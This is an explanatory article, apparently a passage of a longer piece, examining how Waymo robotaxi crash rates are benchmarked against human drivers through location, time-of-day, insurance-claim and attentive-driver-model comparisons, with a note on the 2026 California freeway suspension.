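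Based on Waymo's mileage up to June 2024, the adjustment multiplied the human injury-crash rate by 1.38 in San Francisco, 1.34 in Los Angeles and 1.19 in Phoenix. The adjustment can also lower the human rate, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with relatively few crashes, and the multiplier for police-reported crashes was then below 1.

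The baseline changes as the service grows and the method develops. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used a human rate of 2.80 when Waymo had 7.1 million miles. The present human rate is 35% higher, partly because of the adjustment for location and partly because the mix of cities has changed. Against the old baseline, Waymo's present rate of 0.67 would be a 76% reduction. The newer baseline is better, but the difference between this year's percentage and an older one reflects changes in the baseline as well as in the fleet.

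### Late nights and sober drivers

The data page does not adjust for time of day, though the share of miles driven overnight is four times as large for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues matched the human crash rate to Waymo's driving by both place and hour, using traffic counts from the data company Inrix. They estimated that people driving Waymo's routes and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average human driver, depending on crash severity. Across 127 million miles, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82% below the matched human rate (95% interval 77% to 88%).

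Of the 359 injury crashes avoided in that study, 189 fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human crash rates are high at those hours partly because of darkness and partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. Matching the baseline by hour therefore corrects for the harder conditions, but it also includes more impaired drivers. This baseline suits a city that wants fewer injuries, because those drivers are on its roads. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi at 1 a.m. needs a different baseline, because a professional driver is usually sober.

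Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and miles for taxis and ride-hailing cars across a wide range of outcomes. However, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study, compared the total crashes of two driverless fleets in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers. It found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, over about a million miles, while Cruise crashed much more often, so evidently not every driverless car beats human drivers. Cruise ended its driverless operations in October 2023.

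### An outside count of the same fleet

Most of these studies come from Waymo. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published a comparison that handles unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor incidents from the driverless figure instead of raising the human one. They read the description of every incident that operators reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles, with human drivers in the same urban areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

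Their counts also show how much the result depends on the answer to that question. The first and last rows below are calculated from their figures, and the middle row is their own result.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Certainly or possibly worth reporting to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
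| Certainly worth reporting | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is a bad comparison because it sets every robotaxi crash, however minor, against only the human crashes reported to police. Choosing between the other two rows is a matter of judgment. Teoh and colleagues included the doubtful cases, which makes Waymo's record look worse.

The advantage also varied by city in this study. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

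Waymo's result in San Francisco is the weakest of the three bigger cities in this comparison, although Waymo reports one of its largest advantages there. Teoh and colleagues report a human-driver rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 6.71 on Waymo's page. The correction for unreported crashes and the 2024 adjustment for location would together raise 1.27 to about 2.6. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized region, where traffic is on average less dense than on the streets Waymo serves.

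Their rate for Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco is also lower, at 0.31 per million miles, so they still find a reduction of 76%. The two sources count different crashes, so although neither rate is wrong, comparing Waymo's rate from one (0.67) with the human rate from the other (1.27) would give a reduction of only 47%.

### Rear-end crashes and empty cars

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest where the car's own driving decides whether a crash happens. According to Waymo's data page, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers over the same distance. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an estimated 169 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often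 than into human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, although Waymo's rate of these crashes is about half the human rate. Their share is higher because other kinds of crash fell further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares for all driverless operators. This method needs no mileage data, but without it the comparison cannot show whether any type of crash became more or less frequent.

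Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, when they have no occupants who could be injured. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the outside study, the car was empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car was occupied. Part of the lower injury rate therefore has nothing to do with driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down by 82%. This is a good answer, and the result also doesn't depend on correcting the human airbag figure for unreported crashes.

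Empty miles also matter because they add to the number of crashes per trip, which a rate per mile does not measure. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles, 64% below the rate of 3.77 for people driving themselves. The comparison with human taxis would change less, since they also drive empty miles.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

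Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. A study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re tested how much of the difference in safety this explains. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a baseline that, according to Waymo (2024), draws on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The study treats these claims as a stand-in for crashes in which the insured driver was at fault, so it mostly excludes crashes in which the insured car was hit from behind while waiting at a light.

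Human Progress quotes the numbers of claims, and the data page gives the reductions. The expected claims for newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021) are calculated here from the rounded percentages.

| | Waymo | All human drivers | Drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | about 64 |
| Injury claims | 2 | 26 | about 20 |
| Reduction, property damage | | 88% | 86% |
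| Reduction, injury | | 92% | 90% |

Drivers of newer cars make roughly a fifth fewer claims than drivers in general, so they are a harder baseline. Switching to this baseline barely changes Waymo's percentage advantage because Waymo has so few claims. If Waymo had made 50 property claims, the switch would have reduced its advantage from 36% to 22%.

Chance alone does not explain a difference this large, even though there were only two injury claims, both still open at the time. With two observed claims, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the expected number is about seven, which is still 64% below 20.

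### Tesla and the average mile

Tesla has published the miles its cars travel per crash with driver assistance switched on, using a plain average for American drivers as the baseline. The software now relies heavily on trained networks, but a person at the wheel is supposed to intervene, so the crash record reflects both the software and the driver.

Critics object mainly to the mix of roads, because people tend to switch such systems on where driving is easiest. This can make a system that has no effect on safety appear to prevent crashes. Suppose the crash rate is 1 on freeways and 2.3 on other roads, as for fatal crashes in Waymo's study. If freeways account for 90% of miles driven with the system and 30% of the population's miles, the average rates are 1.13 and 1.91, and the system would appear to prevent 41% of crashes. These mileage shares are invented, but the comparison is biased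 in the system's favor whenever its share of freeway miles is higher than the population's.

The comparison also favors the system because Tesla's cars are newer, as the insurance claims suggest. Tesla has also published a figure for its own cars driven without the system, which is a fairer baseline because the vehicles are similar. This comparison could still be biased, since the same drivers may switch the system off when they reach difficult streets. To remove the bias, Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles by type of road and place, as Waymo does for its surface streets.

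Miles per crash is also an awkward unit because equal increases can reflect different reductions in crash rate. In an example on Waymo's page, one system improves from 750,000 to a million miles per crash and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first system's crash rate falls by a quarter and the second's by half.

### Modelled drivers who always pay attention

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so an automated fleet can beat it without being safe. Waymo raised the same concern six years earlier in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It argued that a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy to pass, and looked for a benchmark based on a driver who behaves safely.

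Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Police may record that someone in a crash was drunk or looking at a phone, but nobody counts the miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo therefore built NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is never drunk and never looks away. Researchers put the model and the driving software into the same simulated conflict and compare the results. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the software avoided collisions better than the model did.

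Comparing the software with a model of an attentive driver is a more demanding test than replacing the original drivers. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Those are good results, but the set includes only crashes that people failed to avoid, so it is biased against them, as Test14-hard was against PDM-Closed. An attentive model is a stronger baseline because it can avoid some of the crashes.

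The choice of scenarios still limits what the result can show. Reconstructed human crashes include few situations that a person would handle without trouble but the software would not. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a wider set of tests, but these too concern conflicts that other road users start.

A model driver can also serve as a legal standard. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a "competent and careful" human driver to separate the crashes a system must prevent from those it may not be able to. In one of its models, this driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after judging a situation dangerous and brakes at up to 0.774 g.

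The test result depends heavily on the model driver's reaction time. At 60 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, the model driver stops in about 31 m. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would need 43 m, and one with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds would need 22 m. If an obstacle appears 35 m ahead, the model driver stops in time, while the slow driver hits it at about 40 km/h. A system that crashes there fails the test, although some real drivers would also have crashed. If the obstacle appears 28 m ahead, a system may crash and still pass because the model driver would crash too, even if the system's sensors and brakes could have prevented the collision.

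The standard is therefore only as reliable as the assumed numbers. Regulators can check them by running the driver model through recorded near-misses and comparing when it brakes with when attentive people did. If the model brakes later, the standard is too lenient. The check must also cover when the model first classifies a situation as dangerous, since a quick reaction helps little if the driver recognises a merging car too late.

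### Closed roads, rare deaths and changing software

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, Sataua reports, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

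According to Waymo, none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't count toward a crash rate. The data page would have excluded them even if they had, because it covers only surface streets. But a driver who enters a closed road at speed endangers the workers there even if no one is hit. Regulators had restricted the service after similar incidents in May, and the cars continued to enter construction zones after Waymo's corrections. An average over 271 million miles is a poor measure of this kind of error, which may be rare per mile but common per closure. The right exposure would be the number of closures the cars encountered, and the right baseline would be the share of human drivers who enter a closure when they encounter one.

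Everybody counts deaths, but there are too few for a reliable comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, people would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, it would have three on average, but a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting a separate result for them. Its figures for the combined category imply about three crashes, compared with 58 expected.

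Local baselines matter even more for fatal crashes. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A fleet that matched the national average would have about three times the fatal crash rate of Boston's drivers and about a third of the rate of Memphis's drivers.

Reimer also objects that the software and the vehicles keep changing, so the total combines the records of many different drivers. Waymo answers, correctly, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. It had driven 127 million miles by the end of September 2025, and it drove more than half of the 271 million in the following nine months. But even a serious fault in the newest version might barely change the overall result. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate over the last 20 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to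 81%. There would be about 27 injury crashes in those miles, compared with 13 under the older software, so an update needs its own comparison with the version it replaces.

In June 2025, an amendment to the federal reporting order raised the amount of damage at which operators must report a minor crash (Waymo, 2025). The total number of reported crashes will therefore drop after that date even if the cars drive no differently. Operators must still report injuries and airbag deployments, so those two measures are more reliable for comparisons over time.
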